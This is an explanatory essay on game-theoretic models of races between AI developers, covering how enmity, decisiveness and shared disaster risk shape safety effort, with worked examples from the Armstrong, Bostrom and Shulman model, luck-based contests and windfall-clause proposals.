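# Winner-take-all stakes and safety effort in formal models of AI races

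## What a model of an AI race contains

A model of an AI race uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It describes several developers, which may be companies or states, competing to build a powerful AI system first. They can move faster by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out the best-known early model, and economists and political scientists have since added many more. The subject became a practical concern in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow their work on capabilities so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that a firm that agrees with Amodei still has to consider whether rivals will press ahead if it slows down.

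### Speed, safety and payoffs

Each developer starts with some capability, which is its ability to build the technology, not counting any speed it gains by cutting safety. It then picks a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). In the simplest models, the winner's *s* is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster.

Precaution slows development, because tests take time and use people and computers that could otherwise be building the system. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of Edward Teller, a Manhattan Project physicist who feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations and tests. Delay would have made the work safer but, as far as anyone on the project knew, it would also have given Germany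 time to finish its own bomb.

Modellers represent this trade-off in different ways. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) gives each developer only two options, an unsafe one and a safe one that is slower and costs more. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the choice is between a full moratorium (*s* = 1) and racing at *s* = 0.85. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) fixes safety effort and lets each laboratory choose how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Fudenberg and Koh let firms change their speed at any moment while a safety threshold rises at its own steady rate. Danger begins when the leading firm's capability passes that threshold.

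A rule then turns performance into a chance of winning. In the 2013 model, performance is capability minus safety, and the highest performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues define performance the same way but add luck, so the leader is more likely to win but not certain to.

The last component of a model is its payoffs. Armstrong and colleagues give a developer a payoff of 1 if its own AI arrives first and works safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and something in between if a rival wins safely. A disaster harms everyone, whoever caused it. Most later models keep this feature. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner and loser both bear the loss from a failure, and in Gan's model a catastrophe at one laboratory destroys what every laboratory had at stake. One exception is *To regulate or not* (2019), where a developer that skips precautions risks only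 its own setback. Results from that model may not hold in a race where one developer's mistake harms everyone.

### Equilibrium

Modellers predict what the developers will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own choice. A small invented example shows how an equilibrium arises.

Developers A and B are equally capable and race for a prize worth 100. The loser gets nothing, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. If they take the same precautions, each wins half the time. For each percentage point of safety a developer gives up relative to the other, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. A developer's expected payoff is its chance of winning times its safety level times 100. Suppose both begin with full precaution and take turns choosing the best reply to the other's safety level.

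| Move | A's safety | B's safety | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fully cautious | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50 | 50 |
| A replies | 0.75 | 1.00 | 56 | 25 |
| B replies | 0.75 | 0.63 | 28 | 39 |
| A replies | 0.56 | 0.63 | 32 | 27 |
| Where the replies settle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25 | 25 |

The best reply to a rival's safety level *t* is the *s* that maximises (0.5 + *t* − *s*) × *s*, which is 0.25 + *t*/2. If both developers start above 0.5, each reply undercuts the last and their levels converge on 0.5. There, each expects 0.25 of the prize and neither can gain by moving alone. A developer that dropped to 0.4 would win 60 percent of the time but expect only 0.24 of the prize, because its AI would fail more often than not. One that rose to 0.6 would also expect 0.24, because it would win only 40 percent of the time.

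Yet both are worse off than at the start. Their cuts cancelled out, so each still wins half the time, but there is now an even chance of disaster. Both would sign an agreement to return to full caution, but each would be tempted to break it, since the first to cut from there expects 56 instead of 50.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe teams gradually reducing precautions in response to one another, although they calculate the end point directly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a paper on having AI firms share extreme profits, describes this process as a race to the bottom on safety. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms can observe and respond to each other over time, both all-out racing and mutual restraint are equilibria at intermediate levels of risk, so the payoffs alone don't determine which one the firms will reach.

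### Descent from patent races

Economists studied this kind of haste decades before anyone applied it to AI. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) modeled identical firms trying to make the same invention. Each firm pays for research at the outset, spending more makes an early discovery more likely, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. In equilibrium, each firm spends more than would be best for the firms as a group, because it ignores how its spending lowers the others' chances. Adding firms makes each one spend less, but the invention still arrives sooner. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that research in a market can be too fast.

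In these models firms decide once and cannot react to each other. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers 1985), by contrast, two players move repeatedly towards a finishing line, and the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, because a player who is far enough behind gives up. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers 1987) adds luck, and the leader then works harder than the follower, with effort rising as the gap narrows. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers 1985) describes a race in which one player wants the patent only to keep its rival from getting it. An established monopolist facing a newcomer may be in that position, and so may a government that fears a hostile power's AI more than it wants its own.

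None of this work includes the possibility of a disaster. A firm that drops out of a patent race loses only what it has spent, whereas a developer that drops out of an AI race is still exposed to whatever the leader builds. The leader may also destroy the prize it is racing for, which gives it a reason to slow down that a firm seeking a patent doesn't have. Fudenberg and Koh say this shared risk distinguishes their model from earlier ones. The older results are therefore an uncertain guide to AI races, because they include the incentive to win but not the fear of disaster that might restrain it.

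### Four meanings of "winner takes all"

People who call an AI race "winner-take-all" may have any of four things in mind. An ordinary contest is enough to tell them apart.

Two bakeries want the contract to supply bread to a town's schools. Each sends in a loaf, and the head cook picks one, though the choice depends a good deal on mood. The winner makes a profit of 20,000 a year from the contract, and the loser carries on with its shop as before. The town holds a new tasting every year.

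Raising the profit to 60,000 changes only the *size of the prize*. The loser still has its shop, and the cook is just as moody.

If the profit is again 20,000 but the bank calls in the losing bakery's loan, the loser has to close. The winner gets no more than it did originally, but losing is much worse. In AI-race models the term for this is *enmity* (*e*). It is the developer's loss if a rival wins safely, divided by its loss if there is a disaster, with both losses measured relative to its own safe victory. At *e* = 0 a developer does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

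*Decisiveness* is how much a small lead in performance raises the probability of winning. Suppose the loser again keeps its shop, but the cook now scores every loaf to a tenth of a point and awards the contract to the higher total. A slightly better crust now decides who wins the contract, where before it only improved the chances of winning it.

In the last variation, the cook is moody again and the town signs a single thirty-year contract, with the yearly profit cut so that the whole contract is worth no more than the one-year contract was. The loser can improve its recipe, but there is no tasting next year. This is *finality*, which means that the first result is permanent and those behind cannot catch up later.

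Enmity is a ratio that depends partly on the prize. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing safely 50 and disaster 0. Enmity is then the gap between winning and losing safely, divided by the value of winning, which is 50/100, or 0.5. Doubling the value of winning alone raises it to 150/200, or 0.75. Doubling the value of losing safely as well brings it back to 0.5, and the developers behave just as they did at first, even though twice as much is at stake. So the enormous value of AI would not by itself imply that developers will cut safety. In patent races, by contrast, firms pay for research out of their own pockets, so a bigger prize justifies more spending. In the simplest AI-race models, the only drawback of haste is the risk of losing what is at stake, and that potential loss grows along with the stakes.

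The loser's payoff, by contrast, strongly affects how cautious competitors are. In the example of A and B, the loser received nothing, which is an enmity of 1. If the loser received 50 after a rival's safe victory, the best reply to full caution would be full caution, so neither A nor B would start reducing its caution.

Labels in the literature can be unclear. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calls *W* the size of the winner's advantage, which sounds like the prize, but a safe loser receives 1 − *W*, so *W* plays the same role as enmity. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes its payoffs as strictly winner-takes-all. That label describes what the loser receives but does not specify how small a lead is enough to win.

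Decisiveness and finality are also easy to confuse, since both make being ahead valuable. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) helps to separate close odds from the chance to catch up. It models a race in which discovery is partly luck, so a firm slightly behind has almost as good a chance as the leader. If research by both firms would lose money and the follower can never move ahead in accumulated knowledge, the follower drops out at once, however small the gap. If the race includes an intermediate discovery that either firm might make first, the follower may stay in and compete.

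### Fast takeoff

Much of the talk about winner-take-all AI depends on the forecast of a *fast takeoff*, a passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI within months or less, which could turn a small lead into a large one. The mechanism usually proposed is automated research, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and the better systems they produce speed up that work further. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe years of advances compressed into months or less, and warn that a state could use such a period to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

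*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two other influential definitions of takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, and calls a takeoff "fast" if it takes minutes to days and "moderate" if it takes months to years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. The two measures can give different results, since capabilities might leap ahead inside a laboratory before there is any sign of it in the economy. For a race, the speed of progress inside the laboratory matters more, because it determines how large a gap in capability a lag of a few months creates.

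Researchers have not settled whether a fast takeoff will happen. Chan and colleagues estimate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if returns to research stay at recently measured levels and nothing else gets in the way. They also list possible bottlenecks, including training runs that take months and shortages of computing power for experiments. Sarma and colleagues describe a school of thought that expects such bottlenecks to delay true superintelligence until a decade or more after research is fully automated.

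A developer can act on a forecast of a fast takeoff long before anyone knows whether the forecast is right, and can interpret it in several ways. It may conclude that the first to arrive will gain more, that the others will fare worse, that a lead of a few weeks will decide the race, or that nobody will be able to catch up afterwards. It may also see a fast takeoff as more dangerous, which is a reason for care. Whether people who publicly predict a fast takeoff make the race more dangerous depends on which of these beliefs lead developers to cut safety effort, and under what conditions.

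## Enmity: how much worse it is to lose than to win

In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the fear of coming second affects safety more directly than any other belief that a forecast of fast takeoff might encourage. They issued the model as a technical report in 2013 and published it in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Its main result takes only a few lines of algebra, and several later models keep its structure while changing one part.

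### The 2013 model

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, and the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level. The losing teams' safety levels don't affect the risk, because their systems never run.

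Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity *e* towards every other team. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would succeed. The assumption fits less well now that developers can test one another's released models. The versions with private and public information have different formulas, but reducing enmity reduces the risk in all three versions.

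### How the teams settle on a safety level

Since the teams are alike and equally ignorant, we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team considers lowering its level by a tiny amount, ε.

The benefit is a better chance of winning. The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have finished less than ε behind its strongest rival. The team's own capability could lie anywhere in a range of width μ, so the chance of that is ε/μ, however many rivals there are. In that case, the team gets its own victory, worth *s*, instead of a rival's, worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × *se*/μ.

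The loss comes from races the team would have won anyway. It wins these with probability 1/*n*, and each victory is now more likely, by ε, to end in disaster, so the expected loss is ε × 1/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = μ/(*en*).

If the right-hand side is above 1, the teams take full precautions and *s* is 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

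Teams stop cutting safety because *s* appears in the gain from a further cut but not in the loss. Winning is worth less when the winner's AI will probably fail, so a team gains less from each further cut as the race becomes less safe.

With two teams and μ = 0.5, the formula becomes *s* = 0.25/*e*. At *e* = 1, each team takes a quarter of full precaution and the risk of disaster is 75 percent. At *e* = 0.5 the risk is 50 percent, and at *e* = 0.25 it is zero. The risk falls because the teams mind losing less; their capability and the amount that safety slows them are the same in all three cases.

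### Where the size of the prize comes in

The formula has no term for the size of the prize. Armstrong and colleagues rescale each team's payoffs so that a safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster 0, which changes the units but not the choices. To recover enmity from the original payoffs, subtract the value of disaster from each and divide by the gap between winning and disaster. The loser's payoff becomes (lose − disaster)/(win − disaster), and *e* is whatever that falls short of 1:

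*e* = (win − lose)/(win − disaster).

A larger prize reduces safety only if it widens the gap between winning and losing proportionally more than the gap between winning and disaster. The table illustrates this with invented payoffs for two teams with μ = 0.5.

| Change | Win | Lose safely | Disaster | Enmity | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.4 | 38% |
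| Everything doubles | 200 | 120 | 0 | 0.4 | 38% |
| Only the winner gains | 200 | 60 | 0 | 0.7 | 64% |
| Both gain 100 | 200 | 160 | 0 | 0.2 | 0% |
| Only the loser's payoff falls | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.8 | 69% |

In the three rows where the winner gets 200, the risk ranges from zero to 64 percent. When the prize grows, enmity stays the same if the loser receives a fraction 1 − *e* of the winner's gain, which is 60 percent at the starting point. A smaller fraction makes the race more dangerous, and a larger one makes it safer. If enmity is already 1, so that losing is as bad as disaster, a bigger prize for the winner has no effect.

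Predicting a race to the bottom therefore requires knowing what the runner-up would get and how much it would care about the difference between that and winning. The payoffs measure how much a team values each outcome, not dollars. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises his point that people usually benefit less from each additional unit of wealth. A loser with a tenth of an immense fortune might then be nearly as content as a winner with the rest, so enmity would be low despite the unequal split. Bostrom cautions that returns may diminish less in future if, for example, money can buy more time instead of more entertainment.

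Enmity also depends on the value assigned to a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* sets this value at −*C* instead of 0. Enmity is then *W*/(1 + *C*), where *W* is the winner's advantage, so it falls as disaster becomes worse for the teams.

### Hostility and material loss

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe enmity, *e*, as the opportunity cost of losing, so it can be high even between competitors who bear each other no ill will. They give two reasons why it might be large. One is rivalry. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. The other is the size of the advantage the technology brings. Even bitter rivals are unlikely to neglect safety in a race to build a next-generation fighter jet, because coming second would do them little harm.

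*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also uses the same number to represent hostility, the benefits that spill over from a rival's success, and how quickly victory turns into military power.

The combined number is enough to predict what teams will do. Two firms that like each other but expect the loser to go bankrupt behave the same way as two hostile states with the same *e*. The number is less useful for choosing a remedy, because better relations do not help a firm that faces bankruptcy, and a share of the profits does little to reassure a government that expects the winner to dominate it militarily.

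Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of *e* above 1, which would describe a team that prefers a disaster to a rival's victory. The no-information algebra still works for these values, and gives a risk of 88 percent at *e* = 2 with two teams and μ = 0.5. A government might have this preference if it believed that defeat meant annihilation for its own people in particular. Such a team would not want its rival to take precautions, but the usual case for cooperation on safety assumes that every team wants its rivals to take them.

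The effect has the same direction in other models. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that higher enmity never raises safety, whatever the competitors know about one another. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that repeatedly decide whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. Most factors in that model can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the others. Enmity is the exception, because more of it either raises the risk or has no effect.

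### The weight of capability

The other important quantity in the formula is μ, the width of the range from which the teams' capabilities come. The smaller μ is, the closer together the teams usually are, and the more likely a small cut in safety is to change who wins. Giving up one percentage point of safety raises a team's chance of winning by two percentage points at μ = 0.5 but by only half a point at μ = 2, while the added risk of disaster is the same in both cases.

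For two teams at maximum enmity, the risk is 75 percent at μ = 0.5, 50 percent at μ = 1 and zero at μ = 2. In general, the teams take full precautions once μ reaches *en*, and their precautions disappear as μ approaches zero.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* interprets μ as the difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. On this reading, making safety easier to achieve has the same effect as raising μ. If full precaution lowered a team's score by half as much, the equilibrium safety level would double, up to the limit of 1.

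Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much about μ, since it depends largely on the technology. Their one suggestion is to steer research towards approaches in which skimping on safety saves little time.

### How the assumptions hold up

The formula depends on several simplifications, some of which Armstrong and colleagues list. It assumes that all teams draw from the same range and feel the same enmity, but real competitors differ. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which some states mind a disaster less than others, as they expect autocracies to. A democracy facing such a rival takes fewer precautions than it would against another democracy, so both states add to the danger.

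The teams also choose only once. In Stafford and colleagues' model, where waiting is possible, enmity affects both which races are dangerous and how dangerous they are. If enmity is moderate or the trailing state is weak, that state delays risky deployment until it catches up, so the gap makes the race less dangerous. If enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it gambles to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. The 2013 formula, with one safety level for everyone, cannot show this difference. It also cannot show that the same payoffs may support both racing and restraint, as they can in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

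Another simplification is that the score alone determines the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption because it requires perfect knowledge of how research effort turns into results. Adding luck makes teams more careful when they do not know their capabilities, because cutting safety no longer guarantees that a team passes the rival just ahead of it. Without luck, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for two states matches the 2013 formula.

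They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. Losers can do damage too, because they run their own tests before the race ends. With two states, μ = 0.5, *e* = 1 and no luck, their formula gives a disaster risk of 88 percent if the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, compared with 75 percent if it does not matter. The risk is higher because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions. The 2013 model understates the risk by counting only the winner's precautions.

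The 2013 model also assumes that each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by exactly one unit. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) instead makes both safety and performance depend on computing power, and either may improve faster as developers buy more of it. Whether cheaper computing makes a race safer depends on which improves faster. Stafford and colleagues argue that making a technology safer can tempt states to deploy a more powerful and more dangerous version, which can cancel or even reverse the improvement. In the 2013 model, making safety easier to achieve never has this drawback.

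The assumption that safety never helps performance is probably the most contested. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, objected that customers may reward careful firms and that AI designed to work closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. One participant in the discussion replied that this hardly matters for policy, because nobody needs to intervene where firms already have good reasons to be safe, and attention belongs on the cases where they don't.

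Both points seem right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, expects trade-offs between safety and performance, but also some design choices that improve both. For example, AI that reasons in a form humans can read may be safer but less capable than AI that does not. In the model's terms, developers would adopt the measures that help performance however fierce the race, and *s* would describe how far they go with the rest. Developers would then start from a safer position than the model implies, but enmity would have the same effect on the measures that reduce performance.

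### Ways to lower enmity

Armstrong and colleagues think enmity is easier to change than μ. They suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Trust reduces the hostile part of *e*, while sharing technology leaves the loser better off and may also change the race itself.

*The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Under some conditions, neither side gains by breaking the agreement, so it needs no outside enforcer. But when technological leadership is very valuable, whether the bargain can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

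Gan considers the extreme case where every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once. No laboratory can then get ahead, and all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Full publication removes the chance to win rather than making defeat less painful. Gan notes that actual publication falls well short of this ideal because it comes late, leaves some research private, and is also open to foreign rivals.

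A merger reduces the number of teams as well as the hostility between them. In the 2013 formula, if four equal teams combine into two whose capabilities still come from the same range, safety doubles even if enmity stays the same. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives another reason to expect some benefit from mergers. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. Consolidation improves welfare in some environments the paper considers, but not all.

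Shared ownership could also reduce enmity. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies developing human-level AI sell shares widely around the world, including to governments that might otherwise be strategic rivals. He suggests that this could make those rivals somewhat less willing to race. Suppose a government with its own project cares only about profits and would get nothing if a foreign company won, so its enmity is 1. If it owned 20 percent of that company, Bostrom's example of a high limit for a single country, its enmity would fall to 0.8. That is a modest change, and it would not address the fear of military domination. Bostrom also describes a version in which one favoured company buys up its competitors, which would reduce the number of teams.

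### The windfall clause

The most fully developed way to lower enmity in the 2013 model is for the winner to promise to give away part of its gains. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues proposed that AI firms commit, well before any of them has a serious prospect of earning extremely large profits, to donating much of any such profits. Their main aims were to help people who lose their jobs, limit inequality and keep society stable. They did not present the proposal as a way to slow a race.

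The promised share rises with a firm's profits relative to the world economy. A firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, 1 percent on the part between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on the part between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. On profits of $5 trillion in a $268 trillion world economy, it would owe about $488 billion a year. If the chance of earning such profits is 1 percent, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the promise's present cost at about $650 million, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year.

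*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to the 2013 model. The winner gives a share τ of its prize to good causes. Firms do not value those donations as highly as their own profits, and a second number, *d*, measures the difference on the same scale as enmity. At *d* = 0 a firm is as happy to see the money go to the good causes as to keep it, and at *d* = 1 it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. The winner's payoff becomes 1 − τ*d*. The loser, who also gets some satisfaction from the donation, receives (1 − τ)(1 − *e*) + τ(1 − *d*). Putting these into the formula for enmity gives a new value of

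*e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

Suppose there are again two firms, with μ = 0.5, *e* = 1 and *d* = 0.2. If the winner gives away half its prize, its safe victory is worth 0.9 and the loser gets 0.4. Enmity falls from 1 to 0.56, and the risk of disaster falls from 75 to 55 percent. Each firm's expected payoff more than doubles, from 0.125 to 0.29, because a safe victory is much more likely. A pledge to give away about 79 percent would eliminate the risk.

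In the paper's model, this kind of gain is common. For two firms that will know each other's capabilities during the race, with μ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, pledging the entire windfall is better than having no clause if *d* is no more than about 0.4. Firms become more willing to join as the race becomes more dangerous, since they have more to gain from safety. They usually remain interested in joining even after learning who is ahead. If *d* is 0.5 or less, a leader that would otherwise take less than full precaution always has some clause worth joining.

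However, a pledge small enough that firms might accept it as ordinary philanthropy would do little for safety. In the $5 trillion example, a firm following O'Keefe and colleagues' scale would give away about 10 percent of its profits. For the two firms above, a pledge of that size reduces the risk of disaster only from 75 to 73 percent. A pledge large enough to improve safety much would take most of the winner's profits.

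The results also depend on every competitor signing, because in the model a single refusal cancels the clause. A disaster must hurt all firms equally, and the winner must be able to divide the prize, which is easier to imagine for profits than for military power. Above all, firms must believe that the winner will pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about contractual loopholes and creative accounting, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* recognises that a firm with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If rivals expect the winner not to pay, the promise does not lower their enmity, and they have as much reason to cut safety as before.

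## Decisiveness: how far a small lead settles the race

However much a developer fears losing, it has a reason to cut safety only if the cut improves its chances of winning. In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, a tiny cut can turn a loss into a win, because a team that scores 0.501 beats a team that scores 0.500 as surely as if it had scored 2.

Real research depends a good deal on luck. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how German physicists mismeasured graphite, perhaps because their samples were impure, and wrongly ruled it out for nuclear reactors. They had to rely on heavy water, which was scarce. Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly but considered only a uniform mixture of graphite and uranium, which would not work without enriched uranium. American researchers avoided both mistakes. Comparing the three countries' resources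 in 1939 would not have predicted which of them would make these mistakes.

### The logistic contest

Emery-Xu and colleagues replace the certain win with a probability. A developer's performance, *k*, is still its capability minus its safety level. Developer *i* beats developer *j* with probability

e^(*m*·*k*ᵢ) / (e^(*m*·*k*ᵢ) + e^(*m*·*k*ⱼ)).

The e in this formula is the constant 2.718, not enmity, which Emery-Xu and colleagues write as η (eta). Decisiveness is *m*. At *m* = 0 each developer wins half the time whatever it does, and as *m* grows without limit the contest approaches the 2013 rule.

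The chance of winning depends only on the gap in performance, so the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + e^(−*m* × lead)). A developer can gain a lead of 0.1 by giving up a tenth of full precaution. That lead gives it a 52.5 percent chance of winning at *m* = 1, 65 percent at *m* = 6 and 88 percent at *m* = 20.

The same probabilities arise if we add random luck to each developer's performance and the higher total wins. Luck then typically shifts the gap by about 1.8/*m*. This shift is 1.8 at *m* = 1, more than the performance a developer loses by taking full precaution, but only 0.09 at *m* = 20.

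When two developers are level, giving up one percentage point of safety raises the chance of winning by about *m*/4 percentage points, which is a quarter of a point at *m* = 1 and five points at *m* = 20. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses the same contest, with a measure of technological uncertainty, σ, in place of 1/*m*. In its model, a country that races gives up 0.15 of full precaution. Against an equally capable rival that pauses, this raises its chance of winning from 50 percent to 54 percent at *m* = 1, 71 percent at *m* = 6 and 95 percent at *m* = 20.

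Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Gan, who uses a similar contest over arrival dates, chooses the contest's sensitivity to fit an assumed racing speed. Emery-Xu and colleagues say *m* is difficult to quantify, but they expect it to be low when researchers must search a wide range of ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one.

### Why risk usually rises with decisiveness

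Emery-Xu and colleagues' main result about *m*, Proposition 4, depends on what developers know about each other's capability. If they know nobody's capability, or only their own, the risk of disaster, unless it is zero, always rises with *m*. If everyone's capability is public, the proposition establishes only that risk is higher in the limit of very large *m* than in the limit as *m* approaches zero, which does not rule out a fall somewhere in between.

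When nobody knows any capability, adding luck requires one change to the 2013 algebra. Developers still stop cutting safety when the gain from a further small cut equals the loss, but luck reduces the gain and leaves the loss unchanged. Without luck, a cut of ε raises the chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ is the width of the range of capabilities. With luck, the same cut raises it by only *g* × ε, because luck often decides the race whether or not the developer makes the cut. The equilibrium safety level is then 1/(2η*g*), up to a maximum of 1.

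The table gives the resulting risk for two developers with μ = 0.5.

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Risk at η = 0.25 | Risk at η = 0.5 | Risk at η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 1 | 52.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *m* = 3 | 57% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| *m* = 6 | 65% | 0% | 12% | 56% |
| *m* = 20 | 88% | 0% | 42% | 71% |
| No luck | 100% | 0% | 50% | 75% |

At maximum enmity, both developers take full precautions until *m* reaches about 2.1. As *m* rises further, the risk climbs towards 75 percent, its level in the 2013 model.

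When developers know their own capability, strong ones take more precautions than weak ones, because they are likely to win anyway and have more to lose from a disaster. More luck in the race lets weak, careless developers win more often, which adds to the risk, but it also makes cutting safety less rewarding for everyone. Proposition 4 implies that the gain in caution outweighs the harm from careless winners.

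When capabilities are public, that is no longer guaranteed. As *m* approaches zero, cutting safety achieves nothing, so everyone takes full precautions. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches its lead in capability divided by η, which leaves some risk whenever the lead is smaller than η. Between these limits the risk can rise and then fall. Suppose one developer is ahead by 0.3 in capability, both know it, and enmity is 1. The model's equations give these results:

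| Decisiveness | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 6 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 64% | 61% |
| *m* = 20 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 82% | 76% |
| *m* = 100 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 96% | 73% |
| No luck | 0.30 | 0.00 | 100% | 70% |

Beyond *m* = 20 the leader's safety hardly changes, but the reckless follower wins less and less often, so the risk falls. If the two developers are equally capable, there is no careful leader to benefit, and the risk keeps rising because each chooses a safety level of 2/*m* once *m* is above 2. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations, which average over many possible capability gaps, risk rises sharply with *m* up to about 20 and then declines only mildly. So for most practical purposes a more decisive race is more dangerous, even when capabilities are public, but that conclusion rests partly on simulations.

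In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use the result to explain why leading AI laboratories publish their capability research and still invest substantially in safety. Under the 2013 model, one would expect a race to the bottom between close rivals. They argue that even moderate uncertainty about the path of development makes such a race not worth the risk. Low enmity is another possible explanation, since it also leads to full precautions in the table above, and we cannot tell from the laboratories' behaviour alone which is responsible. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager advise readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

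### Friendly but decisive, hostile but lucky

Decisiveness and enmity are easy to confuse because people often assert both at once in public arguments about AI. Two hypothetical races show the difference.

In one example, a charity funds two laboratories to build the same medical AI and will adopt whichever system scores higher on a precise test. The staff would like to win, but both laboratories keep their funding and want patients to have the system. Here *m* might be 20 and η only 0.1. A small cut in safety would greatly improve a laboratory's chances of winning, but winning matters too little to justify the added danger.

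In the other, two hostile governments are searching for a new kind of algorithm. Each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, so η is 1. Neither knows where to look, so the winner will probably be whichever team happens on the right idea, and *m* might be 1. Each government badly wants to win, but cutting safety would barely improve its chances.

With μ = 0.5, the risk of disaster is zero in both races. In the medical race, it would jump to 71 percent if the laboratories became as hostile as the governments. The governments' risk would also jump to 71 percent if researchers found a well-marked route to the algorithm and *m* rose to 20. Better relations would not change the governments' risk while *m* is 1, but would protect them if *m* later rose.

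### When the loser can also cause a disaster

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk, because technology races often involve a series of tests, each of which may be dangerous. The United States, for example, failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 before succeeding two months later.

Their extension replaces the winner's safety level with a weighted average of both developers' levels. The winner's level has weight γ (gamma), which lies between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's has weight 1 − γ. At γ = 1, only the winner's precautions matter, as before.

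Suppose neither developer knows any capabilities and one of them considers raising its safety level by one percentage point. If it wins, the chance of a safe outcome is γ points higher. If it loses, the chance is 1 − γ points higher, but a safe outcome is then its rival's victory, which is worth only 1 − η. Since it is equally likely to win or lose, the benefit of caution is

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η) = 1 − η(1 − γ)

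times what it was when only the winner mattered. The temptation to cut safety has not changed, so the equilibrium safety level falls by the same factor, except where developers still have reason to take full precautions.

Two developers with μ = 0.5, η = 1 and *m* = 2 take full precautions when only the winner's safety counts. If the loser's safety counts equally, their level of precaution falls to 0.52 and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 48 percent. Friendlier developers react less, because they value a safe world even when they lose.

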